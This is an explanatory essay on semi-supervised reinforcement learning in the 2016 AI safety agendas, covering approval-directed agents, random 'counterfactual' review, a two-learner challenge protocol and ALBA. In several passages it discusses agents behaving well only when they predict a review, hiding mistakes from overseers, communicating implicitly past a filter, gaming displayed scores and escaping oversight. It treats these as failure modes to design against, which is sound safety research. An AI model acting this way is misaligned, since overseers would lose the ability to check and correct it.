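# Semi-supervised reinforcement learning in the AI safety agendas of 2016

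## What did the 2016 proposal ask a learning agent to do?

In semi-supervised reinforcement learning, an agent sees its reward on only some of its attempts at a task, but its builders judge it on every attempt. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described the problem in a May 2016 essay. In June, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) presented it to machine-learning researchers in general as one way to train systems whose work is impractical to review in full. Christiano was one of the paper's six authors.

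Reinforcement learning itself is training by trial and error. The agent is the program that makes the decisions. At each timestep it observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action; the surroundings change, and the agent receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, which Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Beyond Optimism*, write as π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected value of a sum in which later rewards count for less:

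$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1} r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at timestep t, and the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. Many tasks divide naturally into episodes, which are separate attempts with a beginning and an end. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* gives plays of a game and trips through a maze as examples.

Amodei and colleagues use an office-cleaning robot as an example throughout their paper. An episode might be one evening's round. Suppose the robot finds a sweet wrapper and a phone on the floor. It should throw the wrapper away but put the phone aside, because somebody probably wants it back. The robot could ask the people in the office whose things they are, but it can't interrupt them every few minutes.

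A reward that captured all of this would be something like how happy a user would be after inspecting the office in detail for a few hours. That is the true reward, but users can't supply it very often. If training took ten thousand rounds and each review took three hours, the reviews would take about fifteen working years. Designers therefore use proxies, which are easily obtained signals that predict the true reward imperfectly, such as whether the user looks pleased on walking in or whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot that learned only from visible dirt would get the same reward for putting a phone in the bin as for leaving it on the desk, because the floor is equally clean either way.

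### Where the problem sits among the causes of accidents

The paper is about accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. Amodei and colleagues sort five research problems by where in the design the trouble starts. Most of the examples in the table come from Google's announcement of the paper, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016).

| Where the trouble starts | Research problems | The cleaning robot |
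|---|---|---|
| The designer specified the wrong objective | Negative side effects; reward hacking | Knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way; covers a mess with something it can't see through |
| The right objective costs too much to evaluate often | Scalable oversight | Bins a phone because it could rarely ask whose things were whose |
| The objective is right but the learning process goes wrong | Safe exploration; distributional shift | Tries a wet mop on an electrical outlet; brings habits from a factory floor into an office |

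Semi-supervised reinforcement learning belongs under scalable oversight. The designer knows what good work looks like, or at least knows whom to ask, but the agent may extrapolate badly from the few answers it gets.

The paper treats this category as overlapping with the first row of the table. A designer who can't evaluate the true reward often enough trains on a proxy, which is a slightly wrong objective. Amodei and colleagues point out that this makes side effects and reward hacking worse, since a thorough review would have penalised the broken vase or noticed the hidden mess, and a check for visible dirt does neither. Designers can therefore end up with a wrong objective because the right one is too hard to evaluate, even when they could have described it.

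In 2016 "scalable oversight" referred to training systems with limited feedback. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), an announcement by Christiano and Greg Brockman, described the aim as reaching goals "for which feedback is very expensive". Olah explained that a system that gets human feedback has to use it efficiently, because asking too often would be annoying. The name was not yet settled. The paper's abstract uses "scalable supervision" while the body uses "scalable oversight", and Amodei's slides *Opportunities for Practical Safety Research in OpenAI Universe* (2017) still used "Scalable Supervision" in January 2017.

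The meaning of "scalable oversight" has since changed. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task needs, and Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, uses it for weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reads the newer meaning into the 2016 paper, citing it for the question of how to supervise AI whose capabilities may exceed the evaluator's, whereas *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) keeps the two definitions apart. In the 2016 proposal, the user who inspects the office for three hours reaches the right verdict, and the only difficulty is that such inspections are scarce.

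Amodei and colleagues discussed semi-supervised reinforcement learning in the most detail, but they also suggested two other ways to make do with few inspections. In distant supervision, people provide aggregate statistics about the system's decisions, or noisy hints about the right evaluations, instead of evaluating a few decisions exactly. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a top-level agent learns from rare rewards and delegates the details to sub-agents, for which it creates plentiful artificial rewards.

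### The definition

Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that the agent sees every reward. Sutton and Barto even say that an agent must be able to measure its success explicitly and frequently during its life. In the 2016 proposal, the measurement is still explicit but infrequent. The agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of timesteps or episodes, but it is evaluated on the reward from all of them.

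Amodei and colleagues put this in words, but it is easy to write down. Suppose that the agent goes through N episodes and that $R_i$ is the true reward of episode i. The labelled episodes, those whose true reward the agent sees, form a set L. The label rate ε is the size of L divided by N. The agent learns from the values $R_i$ for the episodes in L, and its score is

$$R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_N$$

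with the unlabelled episodes in the sum. If the office staff review 100 of the robot's 10,000 rounds, ε is 1%, and the other 9,900 rounds count as much as the reviewed ones. A phone that the robot throws out on an unreviewed evening is still a lost phone.

During an unlabelled episode, only the true reward is missing. The robot still records what it saw, what it did and what happened next, along with any available proxies for the reward. For instance, it may have heard someone answer the question "is the room clean?", and it can see the floor itself.

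How episodes are chosen for labelling makes a large difference. If labelling is random, so that every episode has the same probability of a label whatever the agent does in it, the average true reward over the labelled episodes is an unbiased estimate of the average over all episodes. A policy that does well on the labelled episodes can therefore be expected to do well on the rest. This guarantee fails if the agent can tell in advance which rounds somebody will review, because it could then learn to clean properly only on those rounds, and would receive excellent labels despite a poor overall score.

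Under active labelling, the agent requests the true reward wherever it would be most useful for learning. Amodei and colleagues thought this the most interesting version, though they also mention intermediate arrangements. A robot that has seen a thousand sweet wrappers would learn little from asking about another, but might learn a lot from asking about its first umbrella. Because the agent picks episodes for being informative, the labelled ones no longer represent the whole. The agent's goal is to be economical with both its requests and total training time, but the paper does not specify how to weigh one against the other.

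*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), which first appeared at a workshop in 2016, does set a penalty for requesting rewards. At each timestep the agent chooses an action and whether to see the resulting reward, with a fixed penalty c each time it looks. It tries to maximise the sum of its rewards, including those it never saw, minus the penalties. This makes it possible to identify wasteful requests. The opening position in chess, for example, occurs exactly once in every game whatever the player does, so learning its reward could not change any decision, and an agent that understands the rules should never ask to see it. The problem therefore differs from ordinary active learning, where a program requests labels to learn the labelling rule itself, because this agent needs to know the reward only where the knowledge would change what it does.

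The paper also defines a baseline, which discards the unlabelled episodes and runs an ordinary algorithm on the labelled ones. Amodei and colleagues expected this to be very slow, because at label rate ε the agent must go through 1/ε episodes for each one it learns from. If an ordinary algorithm needs 1,000 episodes with every reward visible, the baseline at a 10% label rate needs about 10,000. The ideal is to learn almost as quickly and robustly as if every episode had a label, which here means needing only slightly more than 1,000 episodes. A method that needed 8,000 would beat the baseline but still gain very little from the unlabelled episodes. Beating the baseline is a weak test because the baseline ignores information that takes no reviewer time, and a result is easier to interpret when the fully labelled figure is reported with it.

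To do better, an agent has to learn something from the episodes in which it doesn't see its reward. It can learn how its surroundings respond to its actions, and which proxies predict the true reward under what conditions. Amodei and colleagues call the second task an important part of the problem. Their robot would first learn that asking the user a quick question approximates the detailed review, and later that looking at the floor approximates the user's answer.

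### Hidden reward, sparse reward and unlabelled photographs

Semi-supervised reinforcement learning differs from the already well-known problem of sparse rewards, where the reward is zero at nearly every step. An agent with sparse rewards still sees every zero, and each zero gives it information.

Parisi and colleagues give a small example that shows the difference between the two. An agent stands near the left end of a corridor, with a low-value coin in the leftmost cell and a high-value coin in the rightmost. The agent uses a common exploration method called optimism. It starts with the same high estimate for every cell, heads for the cell with the highest estimate, and lowers that estimate if the reward falls short of it. This works when the agent observes every reward it receives. It takes the low-value coin, lowers its estimate for that cell, does the same for the other cells as it tries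 them, and eventually finds the high-value coin.

When the coin rewards are hidden unless the agent first pushes a button, which carries a penalty, an optimistic agent takes the small coin and receives its value without seeing it. It never sees a reward that would lower its high estimate of the coin's value, so it keeps returning to the small coin, which is nearer. Pushing the button appears only to lose reward, so the agent never does it. Parisi and colleagues then fill the empty cells with visible penalties that shrink as the agent gets closer to the large coin, so that informative rewards are everywhere. The optimistic agent still settles for the small coin, so sparse rewards can't be what holds it back. The best policy in this corridor is to walk to the large coin without pushing the button, because the reward counts whether or not the agent sees it.

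Parisi and colleagues give the missing observation its own symbol, ⊥, to distinguish it from a reward of zero. If a designer instead enters zeros for the unlabelled episodes, random labelling multiplies the expected total of every policy by the same factor ε, so their ranking doesn't change, although the estimates get noisier. Entering zeros does more harm under active labelling because, where rewards are positive, behaviour that the agent asked about would appear better than identical behaviour that it didn't ask about.

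The monitored Markov decision process is a broader framework than the 2016 proposal. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) extends the framework to cases where some rewards may never be observable. Christiano's problem is milder because people could review any given round, but not all of them.

The name "semi-supervised" comes from a different part of machine learning. In semi-supervised classification, a program learns to sort items, such as photographs, from a few that have labels and many that don't. According to *A Survey on Deep Semi-supervised Learning* (2021), the aim is to predict more accurately than the labelled items alone would allow, and this works only if the data meet certain assumptions, such as that items in the same cluster belong to the same category. Where the assumptions fail, the unlabelled items can make predictions worse. *Regularized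 Optimal Transport for Dynamic Semi-supervised Learning* (2021) mentions another usual assumption, that the labelled and unlabelled items come from the same or similar distributions.

That last assumption is harder to satisfy for an agent, because the agent helps produce its own data. A classifier doesn't choose its photographs, but the robot's policy determines which rooms it enters and what it moves, so each improvement to the policy changes what later episodes contain. If the robot starts putting loose objects in cupboards, reviews from before it opened a cupboard may be little help in judging how well that works. Amodei and colleagues raise a related worry about applying distant supervision to agents, for which the standard assumption of independent and identically distributed data may not hold. The stakes also differ, because an unlabelled photograph is only used for training, while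 an unlabelled cleaning round also has results that somebody has to live with.

### The essay and the paper

Christiano's essay is dated 6 May 2016. He published it on a blog about "AI control", his name at the time for what researchers now call alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers want. On his page for the blog, he describes its contents as speculations on the design of safe and efficient AI systems, and credits a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies.

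*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* followed on 21 June 2016 and was revised on 25 July. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané wrote it as a collaboration between Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. In the section on scalable oversight, a footnote to the first mention of semi-supervised reinforcement learning acknowledges that the discussion "draws heavily on an informal essay" by one of the authors and links to Christiano's blog.

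The footnote shows that the paper is not an independent discovery of the problem, so its agreement with the essay adds little. Still, five other researchers put their names to the idea, which is some evidence that it made sense to people who trained such systems. The reasoning behind both texts goes back to Christiano's earlier work on approval-directed agents, which take whichever action their overseer would rate most highly.

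## How did it grow out of work on approval-directed agents?

Christiano first described approval-directed agents on 1 December 2014 in *Approval directed agents*, a blog post that the website Arbital reproduces. He asked whether a useful agent needed a goal at all. People who worried about advanced AI mostly assumed that it would pursue goals, and asked how to make those goals agreeable to humans.

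His alternative is an agent that works for a human overseer. Each time it has to act, it estimates the rating that the overseer would give every available action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate:

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\text{approval}_t(a)\right]$$

Here $\text{approval}_t(a)$ is the overseer's rating of action a at time t. The agent has to estimate this rating, so it uses the expected value. Unlike the sum of rewards in ordinary reinforcement learning, the expression has no terms for later timesteps. An action's later effects count only to the extent that the overseer would consider them when rating it.

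In chess, a goal-directed program plays the moves that win, while an approval-directed one plays the moves its overseer would judge good. It therefore passes over a brilliant move if the overseer couldn't see the point even after long thought. Christiano accepts this limitation. The agent makes a decision only if it looks good to both the agent and the overseer, so the less able of the two limits how well the agent can do.

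An overseer might still want such an agent because the ratings are hypothetical. The agent can predict a rating without anyone giving it, so one person can oversee many agents. The imagined overseer can also use computers, assistants and hindsight, and spend hours on a decision that the agent makes in a second. They can rate much smaller decisions than a real overseer would have time for. In chess, these smaller decisions could be the program's choices about which lines to explore, and a program with good ratings at that level might play far better than its overseer.

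### Why ratings instead of a goal

Christiano expected mistakes in approval to do less damage than mistakes in a goal. If an apathetic overseer rated proposals only superficially, the agent would do careless work, and somebody would soon notice. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error, because a correction would interfere with that goal. This argument is convincing for a lazy overseer but less so for a gullible one. Christiano made an exception for overseers who approve of actions that conceal the mistake, and he acknowledged that an agent might find actions that get high ratings only because the overseer misunderstands them.

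In a later post, *Abstract approval-direction*, he applied similar reasoning to whether a system will accept instructions when it calculates that it has a better idea. He borrowed the extreme example of an agent that considers taking its user's brain apart to learn everything in it. A goal-directed agent might find that the information is worth having, while an approval-directed agent needs only to make the easy prediction that the user would object.

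Approval also makes good behaviour easier for a person to define. Christiano argued that an overseer who judged outcomes directly would have to be able to evaluate the whole future of the universe, at least in principle. An ordinary person might need only a few hours to rate one action. In the later example of the cleaning robot, the true reward is also defined by a few hours of scrutiny.

The ratings have to reflect what is at stake. In Christiano's example, an agent must decide whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes that the overseer knows whether the bridge will hold. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so the agent crosses. Christiano suggests that the overseer rate actions by what was sensible beforehand, and also rate a collapse much lower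 than needless caution. For instance, if a safe crossing gets 1, waiting gets 0.995 and a collapse gets 0, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent waits.

Christiano's 2014 post already mentions the data shortage that semi-supervised reinforcement learning would later address. He observes that there is much more data showing that one thing leads to another than data showing that a user approves of something. He also sketches an agent that learns approval from examples. It keeps a probabilistic model of its observations and the overseer's ratings, and at every timestep it acts on the ratings it expects. It updates the model whenever the overseer chooses to rate an action, even one from long ago. The agent has to act well at every timestep, though the overseer may give no rating at most of them. The sketch doesn't include a rule for choosing which actions to rate or explain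 how many ratings would be enough.

At the time, Christiano doubted that anyone could produce such an agent by black-box search, which means trying many possible agents and keeping those that behave well. He thought that data on approval would be too scarce, and that an agent that earned approval in tests might not seek it elsewhere, just as humans don't reliably try to maximise their number of descendants. He later added a note withdrawing this conclusion. He now thought approval-directed agents could probably come from powerful black-box search or from gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a neural network in small steps. Without this change of mind, he would have had little reason to look to reinforcement learning as a way to build them.

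### A coin that decides when to ask

An agent that acts on hypothetical ratings needs a way to find out what those ratings would be. Christiano proposes one in *Human in counterfactual loop*. He starts with three familiar arrangements, in which a machine acts alone, does what a person tells it, or acts while a person watches and can override it. He then adds a fourth, in which the machine consults a person very rarely but always does what it predicts the person would have told it to do.

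Suppose a system trades assets and is considering a purchase. It tosses a biased coin, which in Christiano's example comes up heads 0.001% of the time, or once in 100,000 decisions. Only if the coin comes up heads does the system send a person the relevant context and ask for feedback. In either case, it then predicts the feedback the person would eventually give if the coin came up heads, and uses that prediction as if it were the person's actual feedback.

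The system relies on its prediction even when it has asked the reviewer, since the answer may arrive long after the purchase. It uses the answer to improve later predictions. The reviewer can therefore take hours over a decision the system made in a second, and one reviewer can cover many machines. A system that made one decision a second would need to consult the reviewer less than once a day.

The coin also gives the program a way to learn to answer "What would a person have said if I had asked?" It isn't obvious how a program could otherwise learn this, because the question concerns something that didn't happen. But as long as the program can't predict the coin, the question has the same answer as "Given heads, what will the person say?" When the coin does come up heads, the program can check its prediction against a real answer.

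For that reason the probability can't drop to zero, at least for weak systems. Christiano thought that a sophisticated system could manage with very few consultations, because it could learn about its overseer from other evidence. For example, someone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" can guess that the speaker would object to a plan that involves dropping them, without ever having seen the speaker object to a dropped box. A weaker system may need regular consultations to predict anything useful, although many similar systems could share the results.

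In the trading example, a simple rule such as "buy whatever will cost more tomorrow" fails when somebody freezes the asset or the purchase turns out to be illegal or unethical. Nobody can list every such case in advance, but a person who looked at the purchase would notice the problem, and a system that predicts the person's reaction well would avoid it. Christiano argued that if the predictor is good, any failure comes from either a prediction error or a mistake that a human overseer would also have made. He did not claim that the coin removes a system's incentive to cut people out. A flexible system with that incentive would have as many opportunities to escape oversight as before.

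Paul Christiano's grant from the Future of Life Institute was for this work. *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016) lists the project as "Counterfactual Human Oversight", with a recommended amount of $50,000. The project summary describes two problems: how to prevent harm when a system predicts its operator wrongly, and how to let operators oversee work too complex for them to reason about unaided.

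### Two learners and an operator

In *Recent AI safety work*, a round-up of his posts, Christiano said he was writing up a concrete architecture for approval-directed agents. Someone asked how such an agent would differ from an uploaded copy of its overseer. He replied that the agent only has to predict approval as well as it can, so people could already build a crude one. He added that the overseer could use the agent's help when deciding what to approve.

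Both points reappear in *Concrete approval-directed agents*, which takes a powerful reinforcement-learning algorithm as given and uses it to train two separate learners. Learner A proposes actions, and learner B can object to them. Each decision goes as follows:

1. A proposes an action. With 99% probability, the system simply carries it out and moves on.
2. In the remaining 1% of cases, the system asks B whether to challenge the proposal. If B doesn't challenge, the system carries out the action and B gets a payoff of 0.
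3. If B challenges, the system calls in the human operator.
4. The operator examines the proposal and may start any number of further approval-directed agents to help. These helpers never skip the second step, so each of their own actions is open to challenge.
5. The operator gives A a payoff of +1 or −1 for the quality of the proposal, and gives B +1 or −1 for whether the challenge was appropriate.
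6. The system discards the challenged proposal and asks A for a new one.

B's expected payoff from challenging a proposal is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, where p is the probability that the operator will uphold the challenge. This is positive only when p is more than one half, so B does best by challenging only the proposals that it expects the operator to fault. The operator then spends time mainly on doubtful cases.

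A's decisions are scored only when both the 1% chance and a challenge occur, so more than 99% of them go unscored. Christiano writes in a parenthesis that these unscored decisions don't enter the labelled training data, though the system may include them "for semi-supervised learning". He doesn't explain in the post how A would learn from them.

It says much more about the operator. In proposing the protocol, Christiano hoped that AI systems could explain their choices nearly as well as they could make them, that an operator with AI helpers could judge the explanations as though she were as clever as the helpers, and that learners couldn't find bad proposals that would withstand criticism. He knew the last hope was shaky. In an earlier version, a slightly less intelligent program filtered everything that A and B told the operator. He removed the filter when he realised that A and B might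 communicate with it implicitly, in which case its lower intelligence would offer no protection. He remarked that this "may serve as a bad omen of surprises to come".

### What random review guarantees

In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano argues that using the coin is nearly the same as the usual way of training a machine-learning system, but more careful. Engineers usually collect and label some examples, train the system on them and then put it to use. This can go wrong because the world changes after they collect the examples, or because the examples contain an accidental pattern that doesn't hold in use. The natural remedy is to keep collecting examples while the system is working, and to draw them at random from the cases it meets.

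Counterfactual oversight does exactly this, and it also fixes the order of events. The system makes its decision, and only afterwards does the overseer choose at random whether that decision becomes a training example. Let x be the situation and a the system's action, and let S be 1 if the overseer reviews the decision and 0 otherwise. Because the random choice comes after the action and depends on neither x nor a,

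$$P(x,a\mid S=1)=P(x,a\mid S=0)$$

Reviewed and unreviewed decisions thus have the same distribution. This rules out a cleaning robot that works properly only on the rounds it predicts someone will review.

Christiano said that randomisation formally guarantees no noticeable difference between training cases and the rest, provided that the learner can't predict it. He thought this guarantee excessive for most purposes and would have been surprised if anyone ever needed a cryptographically secure random-number generator to choose training cases. But he was interested in extreme cases, where a very capable system might exploit any regularity people left in the selection, and he wanted to know that there was a solution that needed fairly few resources.

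The guarantee is only that performance on reviewed decisions carries over to unreviewed ones. How good that performance is depends on how well the system learns. The guarantee also assumes that the reviewers' verdicts are right, and choosing decisions at random for review doesn't help reviewers notice problems they would otherwise miss.

It also does not protect against rare disasters. Two distributions can be identical even if one in a million decisions in each wrecks the building. With Christiano's coin, such an action would be reviewed about once in a hundred billion decisions, and only after the damage had happened. He claims only that a human-level learner under this kind of oversight is unlikely to behave badly in *predictable* ways because of accidental patterns in its training data.

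Random selection also doesn't prevent an action from influencing its own review. If the reviewer looks at a purchase a week later, the purchase may have changed what the reviewer knows or wants. Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, connects Christiano's idea with a proposal that addresses this problem, the counterfactual oracle. This is a question-answering system whose answers nobody reads during the episodes used to train it, so an answer can't earn a good score by causing the event it predicts. Dai regards counterfactual oversight as the same technique applied to predicting a human. Both use random selection, but the trading system acts on its prediction even when the coin comes up heads, so its output can affect the answer that trains it more than an oracle's can.

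The two-learner protocol is better protected here, since the system never carries out a proposal that the operator has scored. The proposal can sway the operator only through what she reads while judging it. But the protocol loses part of the guarantee, because A gets a score only when B challenges, and B's challenges aren't random as the 1% is. If B regularly overlooks some kind of bad proposal, A never receives a low score for it, however long the system runs.

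Christiano ends the post by writing that a sophisticated semi-supervised learner under counterfactual oversight would seem to need about as much data as a learner that uses no labels. He presumably means that the learner could use unlabelled data to understand the domain, which is nearly all of the work, and would then need only a few labels to learn which behaviour people want. He gives no experiment or calculation to support this. If the claim is false, random review could still be sound in theory but need too much data to be practical.

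### The cost of review becomes a research problem

Christiano directly addressed the burden of collecting human feedback in *Efficient feedback*. For image classification, people can label a set of photographs once and train any number of programs on it. Feedback on behaviour can't be reused in the same way, because it concerns what one particular system did.

He uses the example of a program that answers questions. Its builders could collect a database of questions with human answers and train the program to reproduce them. But this training would treat any acceptable answer that differed from the human one as a failure. The program would never learn to do better than its examples, or to give a plain, formulaic answer when that was the clearest it could manage. In a long conversation, it would also get questions unlike any in the database, some of them prompted by its own errors.

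The builders could instead have people score the program's answers. This rewards any good answer, including one that no human would have thought of. But as the program improves, it gives new answers that nobody has scored, so the scoring has to continue throughout training and start again for the next program.

Christiano's most direct remedy was to train a second program, an evaluator, to predict the scores. People score some of the answers, the evaluator learns from those scores, and the answering program learns from the evaluator's predictions. Both programs train in parallel, so the evaluator keeps seeing new kinds of answer. Christiano wasn't sure whether people should give absolute scores or say which of several answers is best. With comparisons, the standard can rise as the answers improve, whereas somebody would have to keep readjusting a numerical scale. He called the approach straightforward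 in some sense, but suspected that making it work well would be challenging.

Active learning and semi-supervised learning are the other techniques on Christiano's list. Active learning corresponds to active labelling in the 2016 paper. It doesn't use the random coin, so it lacks the guarantee that the coin provides. In his interview with Kumar, Christiano gave the example of a phone that alerts its owner to a calendar event during a call. The phone has never done anything similar, so it can't tell whether the interruption was welcome. It sends a record of the decision to an evaluator, who asks the owner. One review can settle what the phone should do on many later calls.

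*Efficient feedback* gives semi-supervised learning only a few lines. Christiano says that practical algorithms will have to combine human feedback with large amounts of other data, labelled and unlabelled, and that this is a standard research problem. But he notes that his setting differs from existing research because ordinary labelled data may be plentiful while feedback on the system's current behaviour is scarce. He writes that this is in some ways more like off-policy reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from behaviour that a different policy produced, than like semi-supervised learning for classifiers. He had nearly all the parts of the 2016 problem by then, but he was still describing them as a special case of existing fields.

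He gave two reasons for trying to reduce the cost of feedback. The approaches to AI control that he found most promising involve a lot of human interaction, so making it cheaper would make them more competitive with approaches that don't use it. The expense was also already delaying experiments on the approaches he favored.

### ALBA

In February 2016 Christiano combined these pieces in a proposal called ALBA, which addresses a problem that infrequent review doesn't solve. An overseer who rates an agent's decisions should be at least as capable as the agent, but people won't always be more capable than their machines. ALBA therefore increases the overseer's abilities along with the agent's by alternating two steps.

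Amplification makes a stronger overseer. A person gets an hour to consider a decision and can consult the current agent thousands of times in that hour. The person and the agent together may reach better decisions than either could alone, but slowly and at great expense. The other step, which researchers now usually call distillation, trains a new agent to do quickly what the person and the old agent did slowly. If H is the human and $A_n$ is the agent after n rounds, then

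$$A_{n+1}=\text{Distill}\big(\text{Amplify}(H,A_n)\big)$$

The person alone trains the first agent, which is weaker than its trainer. In slides from January 2017, Christiano (2017) summarised the process as a repeating cycle in which an expert trains a weak agent, then the two work together and think longer to find better decisions.

ALBA has two building blocks, amplification and semi-supervised reinforcement learning, and the second is used in the distillation step. The new agent learns from the amplified overseer's evaluations. One evaluation may take thousands of times as much computation as one run of the agent, because it contains thousands of runs of the previous agent. The overseer therefore can't score every episode, or each round would use far more computation than the previous round saved. The same slides still list semi-supervised learning among the problems to solve, along with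 robust learning, which here means that the agent must not turn harmful in situations unlike those it trained on.

The argument that the result would be safe is inductive. If distillation works, a well-intentioned overseer produces a well-intentioned agent, and if amplification works, that agent produces a well-intentioned overseer for the next round. Nobody had stated either premise formally, and small failures could accumulate over many rounds. An agent with a low probability of going wrong in the first round may contribute to an overseer that goes wrong somewhat more often, and the probability of failure might grow exponentially.

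*ALBA: can you be “aligned” at increased “capacity”?*, a reply to the proposal, calls it good in practice but questions whether the induction makes sense in principle. Suppose a reward function matches human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances and in the few unusual ones people can think of. An agent that can act only in those circumstances is aligned. A more powerful agent could create circumstances nobody had considered, in which the same reward function might favour something terrible. On this view, "aligned" has meaning only at a given level of ability, so each round can't simply pass it on to the next.

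The objection is mainly a problem for amplification. Distillation only requires learning from a resource-intensive evaluation that the agent sees occasionally. Researchers can study that without deciding where the evaluation comes from or whether it would still work after a large increase in ability. Christiano's May 2016 essay considers only this problem. The person with the coin is a special case in which each decision is an episode one action long, the overseer's rating is the true reward, and the probability of heads is the label rate.

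## Why was it offered as a tractable first step?

Amodei and colleagues wanted to give machine-learning researchers safety problems that were "ready for experimentation today". Much of the public discussion of AI accidents had been about extreme scenarios with superintelligent machines, and they thought this focus could make the discussion needlessly speculative and imprecise. They wrote that an effective approach to semi-supervised reinforcement learning "might be a strong first step" towards scalable oversight.

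Christiano's posts and the paper together give four reasons for starting with semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The objective is precise, so researchers can measure success. A few lines of code turn any standard environment into a test. People with no interest in safety would also want a solution. The cost of human feedback was already delaying experiments on counterfactual oversight.

### How well the reasons hold up

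The objective is most precise when labelling is random. Once researchers fix the environment, the label rate and the number of episodes, they can rank any two agents by total true reward. Work on side effects had no such measure, because a designer must define "change" before penalising an agent for changing its environment. Amodei and colleagues point out that the definition could determine whether a spinning fan counts as constant or constantly changing.

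Results in active labelling are harder to compare, because the paper does not specify how to weigh labels against training time. Suppose one agent masters a game in 3,000 episodes with 50 labels, and another needs 1,500 episodes and 200 labels. The first agent is better if a label counts as more than ten episodes, and otherwise the second is at least as good. Researchers would have to agree on a weighting or report both figures.

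The claim about code is easy to check against Gym, a free library of test environments that OpenAI released in 2016. All its environments share one interface. The agent passes an action to a function called `step`, which returns the next observation, the reward, a flag that marks the end of the episode, and some extra information. A small wrapper can withhold the reward from the agent and still count it:

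```python
class HiddenReward:
    def __init__(self, env, label_rate):
        self.env, self.label_rate, self.score = env, label_rate, 0
    def reset(self):
        self.labelled = random.random() < self.label_rate
        return self.env.reset()
    def step(self, action):
        obs, reward, done, info = self.env.step(action)
        self.score += reward
        return obs, (reward if self.labelled else None), done, info
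```

At the start of each episode, the wrapper randomly sets whether the agent will see its rewards. The running `score` includes every reward, seen or unseen. Active labelling would need one more function to let the agent request a reward.

So Christiano was right about the code, and this was a practical advantage. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) says that shared datasets and collections of environments sped up much of machine learning, but that nobody had yet built a comprehensive collection for AI safety problems. Researchers could study semi-supervised reinforcement learning without waiting for one.

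But the wrapper hides only the reward, which the agent may still be able to infer from what it observes. In Gym's cart-pole task, for example, the agent gets one point for every timestep that it keeps a pole balanced, so the length of an episode equals its reward. If the agent notices this after one labelled episode, hiding later rewards barely hinders it. Converting an environment therefore makes it harder only to the extent that its true reward is hard to infer, however many environments are converted.

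Amodei and colleagues say only briefly that a solution would probably be useful for reinforcement learning in general. They cite a 2014 robotics paper by Daniel and colleagues that had studied reward prediction with direct human feedback, which suggests some demand from outside safety research. This demand makes progress more likely, but it also weakens the case for safety researchers to do the work themselves, since they might do more good elsewhere if roboticists are going to solve the problem anyway. The best argument for their involvement is that roboticists would have little reason to run the tests that matter mainly for safety.

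In *Efficient feedback*, Christiano himself reports that experiments were delayed. This is good evidence that he needed a solution, but it doesn't show whether one was within reach. It supports experiments in simulated environments only if methods developed with automatic scores still work when a person does the scoring.

### From a balanced pole to a human reviewer

The paper's proposed experiments approach that condition in stages. The first uses basic control tasks, such as cart-pole or pendulum swing-up, in which the agent has to swing a hanging pendulum upright. It tests whether an agent that sees its reward on a random 10% of episodes can learn nearly as quickly as if it saw every reward. Failure would have been more informative than success, which Amodei and colleagues thought "quite likely" because the rewards are so simple. They were also encouraged that many existing algorithms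 already trained something close to a reward predictor.

The second stage is Atari games. In the easiest version the score stays on the screen, and the agent needs a small number of labels to learn that those digits predict its reward. From then on it can read the score for itself. The paper suggests several ways to make this harder:

- The agent has to pause the game to see the score, so the information costs it time.
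- The agent learns a series of rougher and rougher signals, for example that certain sounds go with positive rewards and others with negative ones.
- The agent can alter the displayed score without altering the real one, which tests whether it will game its feedback.
- The score isn't on the screen at all, and the agent asks about particular moments, such as how many points it got when an enemy ship blew up.

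Amodei and colleagues thought an agent that requested labels might infer the whole scoring system of Space Invaders from a few well-chosen frames of exploding ships and then learn to play almost without supervision.

The third stage is a task with a much more complex reward, preferably in the real world, such as robot locomotion or industrial control. If learning has become efficient enough by then, a person can supply the rewards directly. The earlier stages have to come first because they reduce the number of episodes a person must review. If training takes 10,000 episodes and each review takes one minute, reviewing every episode takes about 167 hours, reviewing 10% takes 17 hours, and reviewing 1% takes less than two. Three-hour office inspections would still take 300 hours at 1%.

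The score is still well defined at this stage, but it also gets harder to measure. A simulator computes the true reward of every episode and can withhold it from the agent, but with a human reviewer the unlabelled episodes have no recorded reward. Researchers would have to review a further random sample and keep those verdicts out of training. If 90 of 100 sampled rounds were satisfactory, the 95% margin of error would be about plus or minus six percentage points. With three-hour inspections, this sample would take as long to review as all the training labels.

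### Noticing a change and acting under doubt

Christiano hoped that the set-up would also make it possible to measure two abilities that matter for safety. The agent should notice when its context has changed, so that what it learned about the reward may no longer apply, and it should act sensibly while it is unsure what the reward is. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes both abilities hard to observe, because the agent receives the reward at every step and can use it to correct its behavior even if it didn't notice the change.

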